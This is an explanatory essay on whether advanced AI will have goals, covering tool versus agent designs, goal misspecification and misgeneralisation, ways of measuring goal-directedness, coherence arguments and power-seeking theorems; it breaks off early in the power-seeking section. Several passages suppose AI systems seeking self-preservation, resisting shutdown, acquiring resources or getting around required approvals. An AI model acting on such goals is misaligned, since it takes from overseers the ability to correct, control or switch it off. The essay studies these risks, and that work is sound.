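# Whether advanced AI will have goals: built on purpose, produced by training, or absent

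## The question and its three possible answers

AI safety researchers have long argued that a very capable system could escape human control. Most of these arguments assume that the system pursues goals. Whether advanced AI will have goals is a separate question from how capable it will become. There are three possible answers. Developers may build systems to pursue goals, training may produce goals that nobody specified, or AI may have no goals because developers keep it as a tool that supplies information for people to act on.

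In this debate, saying that a system has a goal implies nothing about whether it has feelings or consciousness. A system is goal-directed to the extent that its behaviour is explained by its selecting actions because they lead to some outcome. A vending machine that drops a can whenever someone presses a button is barely goal-directed. A robot that tries one way of getting the can out, fails, and tries another is more so. This definition is rough, but researchers have also proposed formal measures of goal-directedness.

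### One trip, booked three ways

Suppose that someone in Atlanta wants a long weekend in Miami in October.

An oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. The traveller asks it which airlines fly nonstop on the 9th and what a ticket costs, then does everything else without its help.

A tool AI supplies information or plans and leaves every action to a person. Oracles are the simplest kind. A more ambitious tool might take a traveller's dates and $900 budget, compare a few hundred combinations of flights and hotels, and return a draft itinerary that the traveller can change, ignore or book.

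An agent takes a series of actions in an environment to complete a task, mostly without a human approving each step. Given the same dates and budget, it opens the airline's website, fills in the traveller's details and pays. If the fare has gone up by the time it reaches the payment page, it goes back and looks for another flight, because it still has no ticket.

The agent may compare flights and hotels exactly as the tool does, but it then books the trip itself, so the traveller may not catch a mistake in time. If the tool's draft itinerary includes a hotel forty minutes from the beach, the traveller can remove it before booking. If the agent chooses that hotel, the traveller may find out only after it is booked.

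Products on sale in 2026 mix these roles. Byers (2026), in *3 new ways to plan and book travel in Search*, described new features of AI Mode, the conversational version of Google's search engine. AI Mode quotes fares in money or airline miles, as an oracle would, and drafts itineraries. It also takes hotel bookings through to payment, but the traveller still chooses the room, reviews the cancellation policy and approves the charge. Travellers buy flight tickets on another site. Other companies' agents do more of the work. Dent (2026), in *Lola is Booking.com's new AI travel agent*, reported that the agent can book trips, concert tickets and restaurants. OpenAI unveiled personal agents called "dots" in September 2026. They can make travel arrangements, schedule meetings and debug computer systems, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*.

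### How developers make a current system

All of these products run on large language models with ordinary software around them. Developers make such systems in stages, which differ in how they affect any goals the systems might have.

The developer first pretrains a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, to predict text. The network receives the start of a passage and assigns a probability to every word (strictly, every word fragment) that could come next. Training then adjusts the numbers to raise the probability of the word that actually came next. The usual measure of error is the negative natural logarithm of that word's probability. If the passage runs "the flight from Atlanta landed in" and the next word was "Miami", a probability of 0.1 for "Miami" gives an error of about 2.3, and a probability of 0.5 gives about 0.7. After trillions of such predictions,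 the model can continue almost any text, including a travel guide, a furious letter to an airline or a story about someone planning a trip, but it has not yet been trained for a particular job.

Fine-tuning on human preferences turns this text predictor into an assistant. People compare pairs of answers to the same request and mark the better one. A second network learns from these comparisons to score every answer. The wider the gap between two scores, the higher the probability that people would prefer the higher-scoring answer. The developer then applies reinforcement learning (RL), which makes behaviour more likely when a higher score, the reward, follows it. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that the two main forces behind learning in general-purpose AI are predicting text and producing answers that human raters like.

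Developers also use RL on tasks whose results a computer can check. The standard examples are mathematics problems with known answers and programs that must pass a set of tests, but the task could also be booking a trip. The developer sets up an imitation travel site and writes a short program that checks whether a reservation exists for the right dates and within the budget. The model makes many attempts, and training strengthens the steps it took in successful attempts and weakens those from failed ones. Nobody has to judge the individual steps, because the score depends only on the final result. A model can learn methods this way that no human demonstrated, which is much of the appeal. It is also a reason to suspect that this stage produces unintended goals, because training rewards the model for achieving the result by any method that works.

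The last step is to add a scaffold, which requires no training. A scaffold is ordinary software that gives the model tools, memory and a loop in which to act. It sends the model the traveller's request and a list of available tools. The model produces text that calls a tool, such as a flight search. The scaffold runs the search, adds the results to the text and sends everything back to the model. This cycle repeats until the model produces a final report. One trained model can therefore serve as an oracle in a chat window and as an agent inside a scaffold. For example, OpenAI gives every dot a browser, a cloud computer and plugins for over 4,000 apps, as Keverenge (2026) reported in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*.

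A scaffold adds what Bengio and colleagues call affordances, the range of actions open to a system. They treat agency as a matter of degree that depends on affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence. Their example of intelligence without affordances is a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be brilliant but cannot change anything in the world. A developer can quickly remove a scaffold, but any tendencies that training has left in the model will remain.

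### Where the goals would come from

An agent that books a weekend in Miami has a goal because people gave it one. A developer trained the model to carry out requests and gave it the means to do so, and a traveller made the request. This is a task goal, which comes from a user and ends when the task is done, in this case when the booking is confirmed. A standing goal persists across tasks and does not come from the user.

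Developers can also build standing goals on purpose, for instance by training a model to be honest with everyone who uses it. Bengio and colleagues raise the possibility that some people will deliberately give an AI the goal of preserving itself, either because they would be happy to see AI replace humanity or merely because they want to interact with something more human-like.

The second possible answer is that training produces goals nobody specified. Bengio and colleagues distinguish two ways training can go wrong. In goal misspecification, the stated goal can be read in a way its developers did not intend. A developer who rewards only low prices may get an agent that books a flight at five in the morning with two changes. In goal misgeneralisation, the stated goal may be perfect, but the model learns a different one that happens to produce the same behaviour in training and testing.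 If the cheapest flight appeared at the top of the list on every practice site, a model could learn to book whatever is at the top, and nobody would know until it used a site that sells that position to advertisers. Neither mistake, as described, gives the model a lasting goal that extends beyond travel. Most of the worry about training concerns the harder question of whether the same processes can produce such a goal.

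The third possibility is that goals are absent. This can mean that a system has no goals, or only that it has no means of acting on any it has. An oracle, a system that only answers questions, has few ways to act whether or not it has goals, so keeping AI as an oracle guarantees only that it cannot act directly.

More than one of the three answers can apply to a single system. A developer can build an agent to accept task goals while training adds a standing goal that the developer never intended, such as getting high scores on anything that looks like a test. The traveller's assistant would then book trips as asked, and the traveller would see the extra goal only on the rare occasions when it conflicted with the task. A tool can also acquire an unintended goal, if RL on the quality of its answers leaves it with some aim that the answers serve. And an agent may have only task goals, in which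 case it acts in the world for twenty minutes and then stops.

The distinction between standing goals and user requests doesn't quite fit always-on agents. Keverenge says Dots keep working towards the user's goals after the user has closed the chat, and carry context from one application to the next. A request to keep a project moving has no obvious end, so it lasts like a standing goal, but it comes from the user, who can withdraw it. The distinction combines duration and origin, which went together when agents did one errand at a time. Origin matters more for whether anyone chose the goal, but duration matters a great deal for what the system might do to pursue it.

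Whether an AI has goals matters for safety because a system with goals has reason to pursue instrumental goals, which are things that help with many other goals. An agent booking a trip needs a working payment card, access to the airline's site and enough time running to finish, whatever the destination. Bengio and colleagues list self-preservation, control over one's environment, knowledge of it and self-improvement as useful for achieving almost any goal. A system can therefore come into conflict with people without bearing them any malice, because they might switch it off or hold resources it could use. The strength of this argument depends on the goal. An agent buying a ticket gains very little by resisting shutdown, and would have to be remarkably capable before trying made sense. A system with a goal that extends years ahead and is never complete always has something to lose by being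 switched off. A system without goals has no such reason to resist.

### A short history of the question

Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, brought the case for AI without goals into the safety debate. The essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, traces the term "tool AI" to a 2011 discussion between Karnofsky and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. In May 2012 Karnofsky set out the idea in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, a long critique of the organisation that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The institute expected an advanced AI to have a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to every outcome, and to reshape the world to make that number as large as possible. Karnofsky objected that existing software did not work like that. Google Maps scores possible routes and displays the best one,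 but it does not drive the car, and it has no reason to trick a user who prefers another road.

Karnofsky described the contrast as two short programs. Both first calculate which action would maximise some parameter, given a fixed set of data. The agent then executes that action, while the tool shows the calculation to a person, including the likely intermediate results and the other actions that scored well. Wherever programmers can separate the two steps, they can choose the tool version, and Karnofsky thought this version should be the default picture of advanced AI. His post became the most-upvoted article on the forum LessWrong up to then, and MIRI's staff wrote two replies, according to the Alignment Forum's *Holden Karnofsky* page. Part of the proposal has since held for language models, because the code that executes actions, called the scaffold, is separate and a developer can leave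 it out. But the calculating step is now a trained network, and no programmer can inspect it and confirm that it contains only a calculation.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) divided the possibilities more finely, into four "castes", which Katja Grace (2014) summarised in *Superintelligence 15*, a guide for a reading group on the book. Besides oracles and tools, the castes include genies, which carry out a high-level command and then wait for another, and sovereigns, which act on their own in pursuit of objectives that may be long-range. In these terms, the agent that books one trip is a genie, and an always-on agent is closer to a sovereign. Grace pointed out that even an AI with an office job would count as a sovereign. Bostrom thought genies and sovereigns differed only slightly, and he saw no obvious way to rank the castes by safety. An oracle might be a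 tool without goals or a rational agent that can act only by answering questions.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2019 that goal-directedness is a design choice and that high intelligence does not require it. Shah's reason was that a programmer can write an algorithm that selects actions without ranking their consequences. Shah still expected goal-directed systems by default, mainly for economic reasons, and concluded that researchers should look for designs that offer the same benefits without the goals. Shah also distinguished whether a system has goals from whether it is a tool or an agent. A system that imitates a person is an agent because it acts in the world, but in Shah's view it need not have goals of its own. Some readers doubted this because imitating a goal-pursuing person in an unfamiliar situation may require the same goal-pursuing computation.

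In 2012 most AI systems were tools, and agents were mostly a future prospect. By December 2026 agents are in wide use. Many consumers now use dots or Muse, Meta's agent, to research products, find deals and make purchases, according to CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers*. If task goals count, nobody can still claim that AI in general will lack goals. People can still argue that some systems, perhaps including the most capable ones, should have no goals, or that developers should limit the scope of agents' goals. Bengio and colleagues argue for building powerful AI without agency. They also list ways to limit an agent: restrict its knowledge to one field, reduce the actions it can take, shorten its planning horizon, or have a second AI check its proposed actions. Commercial products already include mild versions of these limits, such as the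 approval that dots seek before sensitive actions.

Limits can also come from outside the AI industry. United's ban, announced on 11 November 2026, covers making reservations. The airline cites security risks and possible breaches of federal rules. An agent that complies with the ban could presumably still plan the weekend in Miami, but the traveller would have to book any United flight themselves.

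## How goal-directedness is defined and measured

### The intentional stance

Goal-directedness depends on why a system selects its actions, but an observer usually sees only the actions. One solution is to judge goal-directedness by whether assuming a goal helps predict them. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971) describes three ways to predict a chess computer's next move. From the physical stance, an observer traces electrical signals through the machine, which is possible in principle but hopeless in practice. From the design stance, the observer follows the program's instructions, assuming the machine carries them out correctly. From the intentional stance, the observer assumes the computer has certain information and wants to win, then works out the best move and predicts the computer will make it. By 1971 the best chess programs were too complex for even their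 own designers to predict from the design stance, so a human opponent's best option was the intentional stance.

A goal is worth ascribing only if it predicts behaviour better than the other available descriptions. Without this requirement, even a lectern could be said to have goals. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) imagines a lectern that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put, but Dennett argues that the prediction adds nothing, because we already knew the lectern would not move and chose its beliefs and desires to fit.

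The philosopher Jonathan Bennett argued in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* that a goal can add to a mechanical description by uniting behaviours that differ mechanically. An animal, for example, seeks food in many ways, in response to many sights and smells. A physiologist is unlikely to find anything that all these behaviours share and the animal's other behaviours lack, but the goal of getting food unites them. If a single mechanism accounts for everything a system does, the goal is unnecessary.

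A thermostat fails this test. When set to 65°F, it turns on the boiler if the room gets colder than that. The goal of keeping the room at 65°F predicts this, but so does describing the thermostat as a switch that closes when a sensor cools. If the boiler breaks, the thermostat does nothing else to warm the room, which the switch description predicts better than the goal does. Dennett imagined gradually giving the device an eye that can detect shivering people, enough knowledge of geography to infer that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the ability to buy fuel from the cheapest dealer. Each addition creates more behaviour that the goal covers and the simple mechanical description doesn't.

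A chess engine is clearly goal-directed, but only within the game. Dennett pointed out that assuming a player wants to win narrows dozens of legal moves to perhaps half a dozen plausible ones. If the opponent blocks one attack, the engine finds another. But assuming the engine wants to win wouldn't help predict what it does about a power cut. Its goal is to win from the current position by legal moves, which is much narrower than winning by any means.

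Companies are a less clear case of goal-directedness. Someone who assumes that an airline wants profit can predict that it will add winter flights to Miami, without knowing which managers will decide. The prediction fails when departments pursue their own targets at the company's expense. In that case, it is more accurate to predict from the goals of individual managers.

Chatbots are the hardest of these cases. If a traveller asks for a hotel near the beach, an observer could predict that the chatbot will list such hotels by assuming either that it has the goal of helping the traveller or that it continues the conversation as a helpful assistant typically would. The two assumptions rarely lead to different predictions in ordinary chats. Agents offer more opportunities to test them, because an observer can block the usual way of doing a task and see whether the agent finds another.

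Dennett argued that attributing goals to a system picks out something real about it, even if we do so only to predict its behavior. Observers can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but how well it predicts behavior is an objective fact. Dennett imagined Martians who could use physics alone to predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords as the stockbroker ordered 500 shares of General Motors. They would still miss something real if they did not see that countless other movements would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market.

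### What the single word covers

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, divided goal-directedness into six traits, each a matter of degree:

- self-awareness: the system understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects it
- planning: it considers many possible sequences of actions, including long ones
- consequentialism: it chooses between plans by the value of their outcomes
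- scale: effects that are distant in space or time influence its choices
- coherence: its parts work together towards one plan
- flexibility: it changes the plan when circumstances change

A system can have some of these traits without the others. A model trained on physics data might predict the world very well without representing itself in it, and a question-answering system might lack planning or consequentialism. Coherence also varies between attempts at the same task. Researchers have measured this as error-incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from such variation.

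The debate about risk also depends on how persistent a system's goals are and where they come from. Ngo treats persistence partly under coherence. Ngo addresses origin by distinguishing what designers select a system to do well from what the system itself aims at. Insects, for instance, build complex societies without having that as a goal. The four systems differ on all of these points.

| System | Planning | Scope | Persistence | Flexibility | Origin of the goal |
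|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | None | One room | Until someone changes the setting | None | Designer and householder |
| Chess engine | Many moves ahead | One board | One game | High, within the rules | Programmers |
| Airline | Years ahead | Many countries | Decades | High, but slow | Owners and managers |
| Chatbot | Depends on the request | Mostly the reply | One conversation, unless training has added a standing goal | Moderate | User and training |

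A chess engine plans better than any person, but its goal is too narrow and brief to give it much reason to resist being switched off. Ngo illustrates the scope of a goal with the example of putting a cup on a table. If this somehow required world peace, a normal person would give up rather than start working on world peace. Human goals usually come with an unstated context like this. Whether an AI's goals will too depends on how it generalises from training, and its planning ability alone does not determine the answer.

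*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and tests, describes a protocol by Chiappetta and Mahari, who drew on American case law and philosophy to define intentionality by five criteria: purpose, foresight, volition, temporal commitment and coherence. To score purpose, they examine whether a goal stays stable when instructions are ambiguous or someone tries to redirect the system. A purely reactive system scores zero. They intend the scoring levels as thresholds for managing risk.

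### Measuring how well a goal predicts

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's idea into a numerical measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness. In the paper's simplest example, a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor, with cheese equally likely to be at the left or right end. The mouse sees the cheese and moves left or right. The analyst proposes a utility function, here +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it does not.

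The analyst then needs to know how a mouse with this goal would behave. A clumsy mouse can still want cheese, so for every possible level of success, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random behaviour that achieves it on average. This assumes as little as possible beyond the goal. For a single decision, the probability of each action is proportional to e^(β × expected utility), where β measures how reliably the mouse picks the better action. The mouse chooses at random when β is zero and almost always takes the best action when β is very large.

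Finally, the analyst finds the β that best predicts the mouse's actions. The score is the average log probability that the goal-based model assigns to those actions, minus the same average for a model that treats all actions as equally likely. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

Suppose that the mouse goes towards the cheese 90% of the time. The best β is about 1.1, which makes the goal-based model predict exactly 90%. Its average log probability is

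0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1 ≈ −0.33,

while guessing gives ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69. The difference is about 0.37 nats. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores about 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions, and one that moves at random scores zero. At 80% the score is only 0.19, so the last few mistakes make a large difference. A mouse that *avoids* the cheese 90% of the time also scores 0.37, because its behaviour is just as predictable from the same utility function with a negative β.

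The maximum score grows with the number of decisions, because a longer record can contain more evidence of a goal. For example, twenty choices between two options allow a score of nearly 14 nats. Scores from different environments are therefore hard to compare.

MacDermott and colleagues also proved that if an agent's actions can affect next week only through tomorrow's state of the world, the agent must score at least as high for steering tomorrow's state as for steering next week's. An observer can therefore look for evidence of a long-range goal without waiting a week. But the observer can't tell from this evidence how far ahead the goal reaches, since an agent that cares only about tomorrow could behave the same way.

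In one test of the measure, an agent had to reach a corner of a small grid without being blown off a cliff. The agent's score fell towards zero as its moves were made more random. Its score for the true goal also fell when the target area was enlarged, even though it still behaved optimally. Many ways of behaving succeed at an easy task, so success is weak evidence that the agent is trying to reach the goal.

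The largest difficulty is choosing which outcomes to test. If the analyst counts a system's own actions as the outcome, any system that behaves predictably gets the maximum score, as in the lectern problem. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues think measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs would be uninformative. If the analyst overlooks the outcome that the system pursues, the score may be misleadingly low. The result can also change when the system moves to a new environment. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a system has no goals.

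### Separating willingness from ability

A student who fails an exam may not have tried or may not have known the answers. Most measures of goal-directedness confuse the two. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore asked how far a model uses the abilities it has to pursue a goal that a user gives it. Their measure is

(actual score − random score) ÷ (score with full use of abilities − random score).

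If random choices produce a 15 cm tower, full use of the model's abilities would produce an 18 cm tower, and the model builds a 17 cm tower, its goal-directedness is two thirds. A weak model that fully uses its abilities scores 1, which can be much higher than a strong model's score.

The hard part is working out what a model would achieve if it fully used its abilities. Everitt and colleagues built tasks out of subtasks and tested the subtasks separately. In one task, the model had to stack the two tallest blocks from a set of up to five. It could measure each block any number of times, but the readings were noisy. They first asked the model only to estimate the height of one block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated an agent that made errors of that size and always stacked the two blocks that seemed tallest. Other tasks required the model to divide blocks into two towers of nearly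 equal height, sometimes while random events altered its moves and Wikipedia passages interrupted it.

Most of the eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more readings, then built a poor tower without taking them.

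The ranking of the models stayed roughly the same across tasks and mostly matched how persistently they rebuilt a tower that kept falling. This suggests that the measure captures something more general than skill at one puzzle. Gemini 2.0 Flash did somewhat better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer did not matter. Having a longer text to process did not fully explain the shortfall, because Gemini models generally did better when the researchers led them through the same steps one at a time in a single conversation than when they had to organise the work themselves.

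The method assumes that models try at least as hard on the small tasks as on the large ones. If a model holds back on both, the researchers will underestimate its ability and overestimate its goal-directedness. The experiments covered only goals stated in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues note that a model trained to give brief answers may have a background tendency that competes with careful measuring, so a low score for the stated goal could reflect a different goal. They tested the models in early 2025, without elaborate scaffolds, so the scores are a poor guide to agents on sale in December 2026.

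### Looking inside the model

Behaviour can also mislead when a system has false beliefs. An agent that walks into a wall may have no interest in reaching the exit, or may be wrong about where the wall is. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these explanations in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* by examining a model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model, a complete text map of a grid and asked it to reach a goal square one step at a time. The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares, and from open space to mazes.

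The model chose fewer optimal moves on larger grids and on grids with more walls. Its performance did not change significantly when the researchers rotated or reflected the grid, or swapped the start and the goal. We would expect this if its moves depended on the task rather than on incidental features of the layout.

When the model needed a key to open a door on the way to the goal, it succeeded every time. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the model still collected the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves took it towards the key. In another layout, two equally short routes led to the goal and a useless key lay on one of them. The model collected that key in 67.3% of runs. This figure overstates the key's effect, because an agent with no interest in the key would still take that route some of the time. But the model also reached the goal in only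 71.4% of runs, compared with 75.5% in an otherwise identical grid without a key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competed with the goal in the prompt. An observer who saw only the layout with a door might have wrongly concluded that the model collected keys only to reach the goal.

To find out what the model represented, the researchers trained probes, small networks that predict a fact from another network's activations. One probe predicted what was in each square of the grid with about 70% accuracy, and a simpler linear probe did much worse. The recovered map was blurred. It placed the agent and the goal less than two steps from their true positions on average, even in the largest grids, but it represented walls poorly.

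About 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the recovered one, so many of the model's errors may have come from a poor picture of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal. But the model's moves overall fitted the real grid better than the recovered one, which weakens this evidence. Allowing several possible positions for the agent and the goal improved the fit, but it also makes it easier for any move to count as correct.

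A separate probe predicted the model's next ten moves all at once. Using activations from after the model had written out its reasoning, the best version got the first move right 66% of the time, compared with 42% using activations from before the reasoning and 25% by chance. For sequences of five moves or more, the earlier activations were more informative, but the probe got all five moves right only 7.3% of the time, against about 0.1% by chance. The model seems to start with a rough plan and then concentrate on the next step.

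Finding information in a model's activations with a probe does not prove that the model uses it. Arghal and colleagues tested whether the model did by replacing activations with ones from a grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. The model's moves changed only when they replaced activations in every layer at once, at certain points in the text. Replacing activations in a single layer, at the points where they had trained the probes, had no effect.

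Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, found stronger evidence of cause and effect in programming tasks. They asked Qwen-2.5-Coder, a 32-billion-parameter model, to write code for several steps in order, such as checking whether a word is a palindrome. They identified 122 attention heads, components that bring information from earlier text to the current position, whose output encoded the next step. They could get a correct description of the step from that output over 90% of the time, three word fragments before the model began to write it. When they transplanted the output into an unfinished program in another language, the model usually wrote code for the same step in the new language, and did so 96% of the time in the best case.

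Sen Sharma and colleagues argue that the model repeatedly rereads the instructions, compares them with the code so far and works out what remains, rather than carrying its goal forward as it writes. When they changed what the heads read from the instructions halfway through a step, the model switched to a different step. A goal of this kind lasts as long as the text that contains it. Training could still store standing goals in the network's permanent settings, but the goals in both the coding and grid experiments came from a prompt. Sen Sharma and colleagues also found that models of this size did not reliably keep pursuing a step when something unexpected got in the way, so the encoding influenced which step the model pursued without reliably making it persist.

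### Is there a fact to measure?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They first object that goals are vague. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. It may want to eat now or to secure a meal for later. Each description predicts the same run to the cheese, and adding detail produces endless further candidates. It is also unclear whether cream cheese would satisfy the mouse, or whether legally owning the cheese would count as obtaining it.

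Settings with several agents cause a different problem, because the measure of MacDermott and colleagues fails when the rest of the world can't be treated as fixed. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine two mice that compete for the same cheese and can observe each other. If one moves away from the cheese, it may be bluffing or may have a poor sense of smell. The other mouse's best move depends on which is true, and the first mouse may have taken that into account. Game theory can handle such cases, but only with strong assumptions about what each side knows, and the calculations grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. The same difficulty would arise with commercial agents that negotiate with one another.

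Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that looking inside a system helps to identify its goals. Different systems, or even different parts of one system, can implement the same goal in different ways. Part of a goal may also lie outside the system, as when a mouse finds cheese by searching for something yellow. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and tested whether a probe could tell from the raw connection strengths which task a network had learned. The probe did no better than chance. This is a much harder test than reading activations from a single model as it works, so the result does not conflict with Sen Sharma and colleagues' findings, but it does suggest that a probe built for one model may be useless on another.

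Rajcic and Søgaard disagree with Dennett less than it first appears. Dennett accepted that two interpretations of the same behaviour could be equally good, with no further fact about which was right, but he held that how well each one predicts behaviour is objective. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions and use them only in suitable settings, but they would rather run realistic simulations and watch how behaviour develops.

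Safety work can often avoid the vaguest questions about goals. Researchers can check whether a booking agent tries to get around a required approval, and whether it keeps acting after the booking is confirmed, even though there may be no exact answer to whether it wants a ticket, a trip or a satisfied customer.

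## Whether competence requires goals

Some researchers believe that any sufficiently capable system will pursue goals, no matter who builds it or why. If they are right, developers can keep AI free of goals only by limiting its capability. The two main arguments for this belief draw on the mathematics of consistent choice and on what it takes to finish a long task.

### The coherence argument

An agent maximises expected utility if its choices fit a rule that gives every outcome a number, called its utility. For each option, the rule multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results, then picks the option with the highest total. For example, if a booking program gives a beach hotel a utility of 1, a downtown hotel 0.8 and no hotel 0, it will choose a 90% chance of the beach hotel and a 10% chance of no hotel over a certain room downtown, because 0.9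 is more than 0.8.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley, a critic of the coherence argument, set out its usual form in *There are no coherence theorems*. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Unless an agent's choices fit this rule, it is liable to choose dominated strategies, which leave it worse off in some way it cares about and better off in none.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI will not choose dominated strategies.
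3. So sufficiently advanced AI will act as if it maximises expected utility.
4. Systems that do this are likely to pursue goals, acquire resources and resist being shut down.

The usual argument for the first premise is the money pump. Suppose the booking program prefers the beach hotel to the downtown hotel for the view, the downtown hotel to the airport hotel for the restaurants, and the airport hotel to the beach hotel for the quiet. It has a room at the airport hotel and will pay $5 to swap its room for one it prefers. A broker sells it the downtown room, then the beach room, then the airport room. The program preferred each new room to the last, but it is back where it began and $15 poorer. Sixty rounds would use up a $900 budget.

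John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that an agent's choices fit the expected-utility rule if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms:

- completeness: for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them
- transitivity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers X to Z
- independence: if it prefers X to Y, it prefers a chance of X to the same chance of Y when the rest of the gamble is identical
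- continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y and another is worse

The booking program violates transitivity. Researchers still cite the theorem as a reason to expect AI to maximise utility. *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives it as one reason agents should do so, but adds that the classical picture assumes unlimited computing power. The number of possible futures grows exponentially with the length of a plan, so a real system could only approximate utility maximisation.

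### Why the theorem alone predicts nothing

Rohin Shah's objection is to the fourth step. Take any system at all, such as a robot that lies on the floor and twitches. Let *h* be everything that has happened so far and *a* an action, and define a utility function as follows:

U(h, a) = 1 if the robot would in fact take action *a* after history *h*, and 0 otherwise.

The robot scores 1, the maximum, at every moment, so it maximises this function. The same construction works for a thermostat or a chess engine. Knowing that a system maximises *some* utility function therefore does not help predict what it will do. Dennett's lectern raises the same problem, because an observer could attribute to it whatever desires fit its behaviour.

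The construction works because it allows preferences about whole histories. Paying to go round in a circle would be a waste if only the final state mattered, but the axioms do not specify what the agent may care about. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, gives the example of someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The traveller ends up at home with less money, but the airline has not exploited them, because they wanted the trip.

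Shah also considered a universe without chance, in which an AI could foresee everything. In that universe, the axioms would amount to little more than transitivity. If advanced AI is dangerous in our universe, it should be dangerous in that one too, but it is hard to see how transitivity alone could make it dangerous.

One reply is that nobody will build the twitching robot, because developers score systems on outcomes, and training of that kind weakens strategies that go in circles. This is a good reason to expect goal-directed AI, but it depends on how people train AI rather than on the theorem. Shah accepts arguments of this kind and objects only to deriving goals from intelligence and consistency alone.

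### Preferences with gaps

Thornley argues against the first premise. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is about axioms, not losses or exploitation. Philosophers have used money pumps to defend the axioms separately, but those arguments need further assumptions, and Thornley thinks one of those assumptions is probably false.

The weak point is completeness. Someone indifferent between two pots of $10 will choose the first if it gains an extra dollar, but someone who cannot choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose when the egg comes with a dollar. Thornley calls the second case a preferential gap. An agent with such gaps violates completeness, so no utility function can represent its preferences.

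A trader might try to exploit the gap by offering the agent the album for its egg. The agent accepts, since it does not prefer the egg. The trader then offers the egg back for the album plus a dollar. If the agent accepts again, it has the egg and one dollar less. But its preferences did not require either swap. Thornley suggests that it could adopt a policy of never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. Having given up the egg, it would refuse to take the egg back at a loss and would keep the album.

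This policy protects an agent from every money pump for completeness. It also never requires the agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming and it can reason ahead. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson's money pumps for the other three axioms all assume completeness, so they do not apply to an agent with incomplete preferences.

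Such an agent can still have goals. It might prefer any hotel to none, and work hard to get one, without a settled ranking of beach and downtown hotels. Thornley's objection therefore weakens the prediction that advanced AI will rank all outcomes on a single scale more than it weakens the prediction that advanced AI will pursue goals.

### Coherence as a pressure

The best defence of the coherence argument gives up the claim of logical necessity. Grace accepts that any behaviour could be coherent in principle, but argues that what matters is which behaviour is likely. An observer can always invent preferences that a system's behaviour satisfies, but if the system's real internal preferences conflict, someone has a reason to change it.

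Grace imagines an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, then accepts a $1 discount for limiting the user to evenings. The user now pays $6 for no more than the $5 membership offered. If the assistant likes memberships, better memberships and money, but weighs them differently in each comparison, it is wasting money by its own standards. The assistant or its developer might correct the fault, or a competitor without it might replace the assistant.

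The corrections would probably be small. Grace expects an assistant that values a red ball at anywhere from ten to fifteen blue ones to settle on about twelve. It is much less likely to start wanting an elaborate sequence of trades for its own sake. Settling on one value would make it waste less and push the world more consistently in one direction, which makes it more goal-directed in the ordinary sense.

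Grace does not claim to know how strong this pressure toward consistency is. Humans still make inconsistent choices after hundreds of thousands of years of it, and experiments are needed to find out whether AI models become more consistent as they improve. The pressure also acts only on existing preferences. It can make a system pursue a goal more efficiently, but the argument doesn't show that it creates goals or widens their scope. For example, an assistant could stop wasting money on gym memberships and still care only about its user's errands.

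### What the power-seeking theorems prove

A separate mathematical result concerns the step from maximising utility to seeking power. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy earns the most reward possible. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith, Shah and colleagues (2021) proved that certain symmetries in an environment are enough to make optimal policies tend to seek power.

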